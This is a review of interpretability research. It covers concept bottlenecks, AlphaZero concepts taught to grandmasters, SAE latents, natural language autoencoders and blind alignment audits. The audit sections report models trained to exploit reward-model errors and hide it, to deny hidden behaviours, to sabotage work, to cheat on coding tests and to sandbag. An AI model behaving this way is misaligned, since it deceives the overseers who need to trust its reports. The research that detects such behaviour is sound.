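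Correcting a model's concepts sometimes barely improves its accuracy. Across 1,000 test emails, Bogani and colleagues' model was right 92.3% of the time with its own concept predictions and about 93% of the time with the true concept values. It missed 93% of the emails that asked people to open an attachment, but correcting all of those mistakes would hardly have changed its accuracy.

Simulations and experiments with people also measure gains from different starting points. A simulation compares a corrected model with the same model before correction. A person who can see that a sparrow has a striped chest can already use that to identify the bird, even if the model gets that concept wrong. Correcting the model helps that person only if the model is better than they are at combining the concepts into an answer.

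Many concepts don't have a true value that everyone would agree on. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the values for the birds but only 74% for the emails. It is hard to say objectively whether an email has an "operational tone", which may be one reason corrections helped less with the emails.

Experts disagree too. In the 2024 melanoma trial, clinicians chose the characteristics that explained their diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two clinicians' choices as

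2 × (characteristics both chose) / (number the first chose + number the second chose).

When clinicians looked at the same image, the average overlap between the characteristics they chose was 0.28. For comparison, if two clinicians each choose three characteristics and share one, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Some of this disagreement may be about which characteristics are worth mentioning rather than which are present. Still, a simulation that uses a single set of true values leaves it out.

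In studies with people, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts, while existing methods used hundreds or thousands. Bogani and colleagues used only six for this reason. A standard CBM for birds has 112 concepts, and even its 28 groups of related attributes are close to the limit. But removing concepts can leave the list incomplete, which can make the model less accurate and corrections less effective.

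People's corrections have worked well in at least one setting, a system described by Furby and colleagues that recommends documents using concepts for each user's interests. When users edited these concepts, recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. Users know their own interests better than the system does, whereas someone correcting a medical image or a photograph of an unfamiliar bird may know less than the model.

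## Can a model's own concepts be put into words for people?

In the trials of concept bottlenecks, people already had a word for every concept, which limits what they can learn from a model. A model that outperforms experts may do so partly because it relies on a pattern that no expert has noticed, and nobody can list such a pattern in advance.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

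Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible sequences of moves and settles on one. The researchers compared the network's activations along this preferred sequence with those along sequences that the search had rated lower. They looked for a non-zero vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected sequence. A vector like this might represent how active White's pieces are, for example. Reversing the inequality finds things that the preferred sequence avoids. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

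Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters:

- Teachability: they collected other positions that fit the vector and trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of them. This "student" had initially agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the moves. They kept the concept if the student then did better on positions it hadn't seen. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
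- Novelty: they tried to rebuild the vector from the main directions in the network's activations, first on AlphaZero's games and then on games between human grandmasters. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts survived both filters. These concepts are "novel" only in a narrow sense, because the second filter compares activations on two samples of games and can't show that no player knows the concept.

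The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

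| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the ordinary standard error over the 13 concepts can't be less than about 0.32, and the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is probably real, but much less certain than the reported standard error implies.

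It's also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may simply have realised that the puzzles had strange answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think that top players look for such moves anyway. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions could have settled the question. The researchers used this control for the student network, which learned much less from random positions, but they didn't use it for the grandmasters.

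In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the move "clever" and went from solving none of this concept's four puzzles to solving two.

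The researchers never told the grandmasters what any concept was, and weren't sure themselves. They describe this one as involving exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals and improving the placement of pieces, but that description is broad enough to fit a lot of good chess, and they warn that it may not capture the whole idea. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned it from examples rather than from a verbal explanation.

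### New words for a model's concepts

Few people can generalise from a handful of examples as well as a chess champion, so in other fields a model's concepts may have to be put into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that these words should be new. If researchers find a neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text fairly well and call it the "sentiment neuron", people will tend to assume it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that the model's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out yet. People can also combine a word with the rest of the language, which they can't do with a list of activations.

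Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing words can describe anything at sufficient length. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a long description every time and could never form "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient. But a new word only refers to a concept, and people still have to learn what it means, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge.

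Neologism learning adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. Researchers train only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, using data about which responses are preferable. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts. One new word controlled the length of responses and another made them more varied.

Those two words carry human concepts into the model. A third word was meant to stand for the model's own notion of a good response and convey it to people. They can ask for such a response and see what the model produces.

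Researchers can also ask the model what a new word means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) does this with a questionnaire that asks the model, for example, to describe the kind of response the word refers to. Another language model, Gemini, then summarises the answers. One new word had been trained to produce incorrect answers, starting from the embedding of the word "single". The model's description of it mentioned incorrect answers, so training had given the word a new meaning that the model could partly report.

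This case is easy to check because the researchers chose the meaning. For a word that stands for a concept only the model has, nobody has a definition to compare the description with. Researchers could test the description by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and seeing whether the model behaves the same way. Even if it does, the description might capture only part of the concept. Some questions also failed to produce useful descriptions for some words.

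New words worked better than prompts with a few examples when the researchers wanted an answer to have several properties at once, such as being short and containing numbers. The advantage was largest for combinations that included a more complex property they called "likely". So a new word can help control a model even if nobody can fully explain the word.

### Naming units automatically

Because an SAE can have millions of latents, language models usually name them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software for this and offers five new ways to score the results. The basic procedure is simple:

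1. Collect the texts that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Ask a language model what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model along with new texts, and have it predict which of them activate the latent.

Suppose the description is "kitchen equipment", and 50 of 100 new texts activate the latent. If the second model picks 45 of those 50 and wrongly picks 5 of the others, it is right about 90 of the 100 texts.

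A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active, but not that the original model uses the latent or that the latent corresponds to one of the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues' near-random SAE did almost as well as the fully trained one on a test of this kind. The choice of texts also matters, since only French texts showed that the description "mentions of living rooms" was too broad.

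Even with accurate names for the latents, people would have a lot to read. An ordinary SAE processes one token at a time, so if 50 latents are active at each token, a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 activations to interpret. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes this way of studying conversations as unwieldy.

It describes a possible remedy, an SAE that works on the average activations over a whole message. In one test, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and incorrectly answered 95. The strongest latents in an ordinary SAE concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest latent in the averaged one concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Averaging made the descriptions of messages more relevant but less detailed. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged latents as a description 77%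 of the time, but it could use them to pick the right message out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary latents.

### Translating activations into text

*LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, without using a dictionary. To get training data, researchers give the other model an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and record its activations. Because they chose the instruction, they know the right answers to questions about what that model is going to do.

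Models like this can give fluent but wrong answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Rewording the question changed their scores by up to 10%. When the researchers asked one why an assistant had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up story about users choosing a memorable brand name. The small, narrow set of training questions probably made these problems worse. But a question always contains hints, and a model can build a plausible answer from them without using the activations.

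Their own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), asks no question. It resembles an SAE, but it replaces the list of latents with a written description:

1. A copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
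3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖².

Both copies first learn from summaries of the text that produced each activation. Without this step, some early versions began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. After this initial training, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Full training raises this to 60–80%.

Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the vector, even if it is false or unreadable. The two copies could therefore develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

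False statements were a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about general themes were more reliable than those about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Further training improved the reconstructions but didn't reduce the rate of false statements. That makes sense, because even the wrong chronicle's name indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history.

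These checks cover only the parts of a description that are about the text. People can read the text themselves and mainly want to know what the model is doing with it. The researchers had to use indirect evidence to check that. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. So the description had captured something that affects the answer, but editing it did not reliably control the answer.

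Descriptions can also miss things. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. This suspicion appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own writing. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

### Do these methods still need interpretable units?

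Neither new words nor NLAs require any single component of the network to have a clear meaning. A new word is an extra input, and an NLA processes a whole activation vector at once. AlphaZero's concept vectors are closer to interpretable units, but nobody had to interpret them. Researchers used them to select puzzles, and the grandmasters saw only the puzzles.

In one direct comparison, text also worked better than units. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model with a hidden flaw. The model's training had included a made-up study of errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and had taught it to exploit those errors and hide that it did so. With an NLA, the agents could find this underlying cause without seeing the training data. An SAE didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for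 the general idea of exploiting errors in reward models. However, NLAs trained on a later layer also missed the general idea, and their text mentioned specific symptoms instead.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. It used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would shift towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough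 to be a primary line of defence, however. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata still defends individual neurons as interpretable units, using evidence from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with newer design features and the same size and training data. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis in an informal essay. If it also holds for language models, people could name neurons directly without an SAE, but would still have to check that the names were right.

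For now, units are useful for checking translations. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers then traced how much individual SAE latents influenced the answer. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it had more influence than the latent for the tool's result.

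## Can interpretable units reveal faults that accuracy scores hide?

A network can give right answers for the wrong reasons. The lipstick classifier that Zhang and Zhu describe kept nearly the same score when researchers masked the mouth. Its error rate for lipstick was 8.1%, below its average of 11.1% across all the attributes it predicted, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Masking the mouth confirms a fault that somebody already suspects. Finding an unsuspected fault is harder, and interpretable units ought to help most there, because people can see what a network responds to before they have a theory about what is wrong.

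### Comparing a network's associations with people's

The lipstick classifier comes from Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017), in *Examining CNN Representations with respect to Dataset Bias*, who trained it to predict 40 attributes of celebrity faces. Their method looks for faults without any test images:

1. For each attribute, find the activations that most affect its score in an image, and list how strongly each one raises or lowers the score.
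2. For each pair of attributes, compute the cosine similarity of their two lists. It is near 1 if the network uses the same evidence for both attributes, near 0 if it uses different evidence, and near −1 if the evidence for one counts against the other.
3. Compare the similarities with what people expect. The researchers labelled 597 pairs of face attributes, mostly as unrelated.

Suppose a network has three patterns, for the mouth, the hair and the eyes. If it detected smiling only from the mouth and black hair only from the hair, the lists for smiling and black hair would be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a similarity of 0. If it relied mostly on the eyes for both, the lists might be (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), with a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8. People expect smiling and black hair to be unrelated, so a similarity of 0.8 suggests a fault.

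Because a label like "unrelated" doesn't specify an exact similarity, the method takes the typical range from all the pairs with that label and uses KL divergence to measure how far each pair departs from it. This works only if the network has learned most pairs properly. Lipstick and double chin were among the four attributes with the largest conflicts, although the network's error rate was below average on both.

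A conflict also predicts which images the network will get wrong. If the network wrongly treats two attributes as going together, it should do badly on images that show only one of them. Zhang and colleagues checked this on labelled test images and compared their method with one that uses only how often attributes occur together in the training labels.

| Predicted faults | Accuracy lost, using the network's activations | Accuracy lost, using label counts |
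| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, top 5 | 33.6 points | 13.7 points |
| Faces, top 25 | 17.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Scenes, top 40 | 29.7 points | 27.5 points |
| Scenes, top 50 | 26.9 points | 23.7 points |

Looking inside the network helped a lot on faces, but counting labels did nearly as well on scenes. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately biased the training data for 70 networks. A slight bias linking heavy makeup to pointy noses had a large effect on the network, while a similar bias linking men to oval faces had little effect. The data alone therefore don't show which biases a network will pick up.

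Still, the method can only find conflicts between attributes on the list, and it depends on people's opinions about how those attributes are related. One of the "blind spots" it reported was that the network didn't associate earrings with attractiveness, which may not be a fault. The method also doesn't need named units. The activations came from the first convolutional layer, which mostly responds to simple shapes such as edges, and people described only the relations between attributes.

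### Checking a text version of the image

Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) made the intermediate step fully readable in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*. Their system turns a photograph into a caption and ten questions with answers, then uses only this text to decide which of 80 kinds of object are present. If the system misses a giraffe because the text never mentions it, a person can see this by reading the text.

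In a test with 1,000 photographs, users looked at each photograph and its text and marked the objects they thought the system would get wrong. The system missed 614 objects and reported 588 that weren't there. Users caught 308 of the missed objects and 213 of the false reports, or 43% of the 1,202 mistakes. About 60% of their warnings were right.

Bucher and colleagues also measured how much discarding suspicious labels improved the system's average precision, a score for how well it ranks images by whether they contain an object. Average precision was 54.3% when no labels were discarded.

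| How suspicious labels were chosen | Labels kept | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By users | 96% | 84.2% |
| By a trained classifier | 93% | 79.8% |
| By the system's own low confidence | 93% | 66.1% |

Users did much better than the confidence scores, but they could see the photographs, and anyone who sees a giraffe can tell that "no giraffe" is wrong without reading the text. The experiment had no group that saw the photographs and the system's answers without the text, so it doesn't show how much the text helped. It also concerns mistakes on single images, and a person would still have to notice a pattern across them to discover a general fault.

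### Sorting neurons into core and spurious

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, came closer to discovering faults. They asked people whether each of a network's important neurons responded to the object itself or to something around it. They used a ResNet-50 trained on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, because neurons in such networks tend to match visible things more clearly.

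For each class, the researchers multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight in the class's score and kept the five neurons with the highest results. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated a neuron most, with the relevant regions highlighted. Five workers voted on whether the neuron responded to the main object ("core") or to a separate object or the background ("spurious"), and the majority decided.

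Workers labelled 160 of 1,160 class-neuron pairs as spurious, and these affected 93 of the 232 classes. For example, fingers were a spurious feature for the class "band aid". The workers noticed the fingers by way of the neuron, so nobody had to think of them in advance.

To find out whether such features matter, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions of the 65 images of a class that activated each neuron most, then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on these images. The network identified drakes (male ducks) largely by their surroundings. Its accuracy on drakes was 95.4% without the noise. It fell by at least 41.5 points when noise was added to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when noise was added to any of the core regions, such as the head.

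In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the most important spurious region with the least important core one. Averaged over classes, though, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers labelled 630 of 5,000 class-neuron pairs as spurious, affecting 357 classes. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for skis and marmots but core for valleys and volcanoes. The fault therefore lies in how the network uses a neuron for a particular class, and deleting the neuron to repair that class could harm others that need it.

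This is good evidence that readable neurons can help people discover faults. But the neurons came from one network and the accuracy drops from others. The labels therefore describe misleading patterns in the dataset, and the network under test doesn't need interpretable units. The search stops at five neurons per class and probably misses spurious neurons ranked lower, since workers found more of them at the fourth and fifth ranks than higher up. Singla and Feizi also warn that people may miss signals that highlighted regions can't show.

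### Planted faults that users don't know about

Nobody knows how many spurious features ImageNet contains, so we can't say what share the workers found. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding spurious features themselves. They worked with hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

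A model counted as faulty if adding the signal to images that lacked it switched more than 85% of the model's answers to that class. It counted as normal if the figure was below 10% for all three signals.

The concept-based method they tested was TCAV. A user supplies example images of a concept, and the method finds a direction in the network's activations that separates those images from others. It then measures how much moving in that direction changes a class's score. When the user supplied images of tags or stripes, TCAV revealed that the faulty models relied on them. It didn't reveal reliance on the blur, even when the user tested for it.

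Users who don't suspect a tag won't supply images of tags. For the hand x-rays, they would probably test regions that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues compared scores for such ordinary concepts and found no statistically significant difference between faulty and normal models.

Heat maps are meant to highlight the pixels that influence a model's answer. They marked a visible tag when the model relied on it, but often also when it didn't. TCAV made this mistake less often.

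The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
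| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores had a small effect. They lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is neutral and wouldn't stop anyone from using the model.

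A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals, and offers a way to compare types of explanation on this task. But it evaluates the explanations themselves, and the user study suggests people can overlook a signal even when the explanation contains evidence of it.

Singla and Feizi avoid TCAV's main limitation by taking concepts from a network rather than from the user's guesses. Adebayo and colleagues tried an automatic method with a similar aim, which cuts images into segments and tests each one as a concept. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. They didn't test neuron labelling on planted signals, so we don't know how often neuron labelling would miss a fault.

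### A language model with a hidden objective

In the most ambitious test of discovery, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025, four teams investigated a language model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model had learned to exploit errors in reward models and to hide that it did so, like the model that added chocolate to recipes in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this hidden objective.

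The investigation included an SAE, but the model's ordinary text also contained clues to its hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways Marks and colleagues got around the model's training to hide that objective. Something about the reward-model errors appeared in 1.2% of samples when they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person text about an assistant. At the higher rate, twenty independent samples would have a 91% chance of including at least one such clue, so the teams' success doesn't by itself show that anyone needed an SAE.

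The replication trained another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have the same objective and hide it more thoroughly. Both sampling tricks failed almost completely, as did automated questioning. The researchers then used an existing SAE for Llama to examine the 20 latents that were most active at the start of the model's answers. One was active wherever the model exploited an error, whether by recommending a film, adding needless decimals or urging people to vote. It was also active on the documents that had taught the model about these errors.

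This latent connects behaviours that seem unrelated, which is what an investigator would need. But the researchers already knew the objective when they noticed the latent. In the original Llama, it is polysemantic and responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so a description based on ordinary text would probably not make anyone suspicious. The researchers didn't run a blind investigation, and say they are unsure whether finding the latent would have helped one.

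### Interpretability tools compared with questioning the model

People can investigate a given model blind only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start without that knowledge each time. *AuditBench* uses such an agent to compare tools on 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and has been trained to deny it.

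The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| Tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
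| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools didn't help. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. On the easiest models to investigate, the five tools that used internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger form of training against confessing, the same five tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points.

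The SAE did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. But two of the prompting tools led to success in 15 of 16 investigations, so the agent didn't need the SAE even in this case.

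In another case, the agent failed to make good use of a clue from the SAE. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. One of the active SAE latents concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating on tests.

So part of the weakness may lie with the agent, and a more capable one might make better use of the latents, although the same agent also used the prompting tools. The SAE tool also recorded activations on only 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear in special circumstances. The results agree with the experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which an SAE revealed symptoms of a hidden flaw but not its cause.

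Ordinary testing can be enough when a model doesn't hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a researcher two hours to examine five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. The researcher classified all five correctly by reading some of the roughly 2,100 conversations that an automated agent had held with each. The agent's own reports identified only one saboteur, because their averages and summaries obscured the evidence in individual conversations. None of the models had been trained to conceal the sabotage.

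Access to a model's internals may matter more when its behaviour reveals less. *AuditBench* cites an investigation by Taylor and colleagues in which questioning wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. It also cites an agent by Minder and colleagues that compared a model's activations before and after additional training. This agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model, but the method needs a copy of the model from before the training.

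## Does editing units repair image and scientific models?

Once people know which unit causes a fault, the simplest repair is to switch it off. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this with a GAN that generates pictures of scenes and sometimes produces visual artifacts. For each of the 512 units in one layer, a person looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most. For some units, these images repeatedly showed artifacts, and the person flagged 20 such units in about ten minutes. The researchers then set those 20 units to zero.

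They measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. They also asked people whether the edited or the original image looked more realistic.

| Units switched off | FID | People preferred the edited image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

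The comparison with random units shows that the gain came from choosing the right units. But the FID scores come from 10,000 images that activated the flagged units strongly, so the average improvement over all the GAN's images is probably smaller. Bau and colleagues report that the parts of the images without artifacts stayed the same. They didn't compare the edit with further training.

A person may not have to flag the units. The researchers also ranked units automatically, by the FID of the images that activated each one most. The person had flagged ten of the 20 worst units, and switching off all 20 also repaired the images. The ranking is sometimes wrong, though. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) shows a unit with the fifth-worst score whose images look natural.

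### Removing an object from an image generator

Bau and colleagues found that switching off units in a GAN doesn't always remove what they represent. In a GAN that generates conference rooms, switching off 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of them from the images, but doing the same for tables or chairs only made them smaller or sparser. Later layers can also override a change. When the researchers activated the units for doors in a GAN that generates churches, doors appeared on buildings but never in the sky.

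Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tried to remove 20 kinds of object, such as birds and horses, from a newer image generator, SDXL-Turbo. The method works as follows:

1. A segmentation model outlines the object in generated images.
2. The method ranks an SAE's latents by how much more active they are inside these outlines than inside those of other objects.
3. It keeps the smallest number of top latents from which a simple classifier can still detect the object well.
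4. Whenever those latents are active, it multiplies them by a negative number, which pushes the image away from the object.

The tests used 1,000 prompts that combined each object with 50 artistic styles. SAeUron, an earlier method, also uses SAE latents.

| Method | How it sets the strength of the edit | Object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised | Style still recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
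| ESSI | Automatically, without generating images | 67.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| SAeUron | Automatically, without generating images | 72.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| ESSI | By trying several strengths | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| SAeUron | By trying several strengths | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% |

The side effects are small, but removal is often incomplete. Baker warns that later layers and the text prompt can restore the object. The automatic setting looks for a strength at which a probe on the edited layer detects the object in at most 5% of the places where it did before. A classifier still recognised the object in 32.4% of the finished images. Some of these failures may come from objects for which even the maximum strength didn't reach the 5% target, but the result shows that removing an object at one layer doesn't guarantee that it will be absent from the image.

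ESSI's main advantage is speed. Choosing its latents takes about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's search, but once trying several strengths is included, ESSI needs only about eight times less. The comparison covers only methods that use SAEs, so it doesn't show whether retraining the generator to forget an object would work better.

### Deleting a concept from a classifier

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), correcting a concept's value changes the answer for one image. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) instead changes how much a concept counts towards a class, which affects every image.

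Their method turns an existing network into a CBM. For each concept, it finds a direction in the network's activations, either from 50 pairs of example images or from CLIP's embedding of the concept's name. The concept's value for an image is how far the image's activations extend in that direction. A linear layer then learns to predict the class from these values, so people can read how much "dog" counts towards "table".

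Suppose every table in the training images has a dog beside it, and "dog", "wood" and "legs" have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the class "table". The repair sets the weight of "dog" to zero. The remaining weights total 0.4, so the model would predict "table" too rarely. The method therefore multiplies them by 1 + 0.6/0.4 = 2.5, giving 0.75 and 0.25, which restores the original total of 1.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on ten such faults that they already knew about. They then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to repair nine models without telling them what was wrong. In one case, every training image of a keyboard also contained a cat. Participants saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and chose which to delete. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

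| Repair | Accuracy, known faults | Accuracy, user study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Delete random concepts | – | 60.4% |
| Delete the known concept | 68.6% | – |
| Delete it and rescale the rest | 75.0% | – |
| Delete the concepts people chose | – | 71.9% |
| Delete the best concepts, chosen using test data | – | 74.0% |
| Fine-tune on images without the false pattern | 85.9% | 82.4% |

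All 30 participants improved average accuracy. They achieved over 80% of the gain from the best deletions, so their judgment wasn't the main limit. But they achieved only about half the gain from fine-tuning (training the model further on new images), because deleting "cat" stops the model from relying on cats but adds no new information about keyboards.

The edit is still useful when nobody has images of keyboards without cats. If such images are available, fine-tuning is clearly better, though the comparison doesn't show how many are needed. Choosing the concepts may not require a person, since a cat obviously isn't part of a keyboard. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) uses a vision-language model to guide corrections of this kind.

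The user study measured accuracy only on the affected class, so any harm to other classes wouldn't show up. Converting a network into a CBM can also make it less accurate. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with one set of concepts. An extra path that bypasses the concepts raised it to 68.0%, but that path can still carry information about a deleted concept. With the extra path, the gain from repairing known faults fell from 9.3 to 5.8 points, although the gain in the user study hardly changed.

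### Marking a prototype as wrong

A model can relearn a deleted shortcut if it trains further on the same biased images. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) therefore make people's corrections part of the training.

A part-prototype network stores a few patches from the training images of each class, such as a bird's head, and looks for similar patches in new images. If d is the distance between the network's representations of a prototype and a patch, the prototype's activation is

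log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)],

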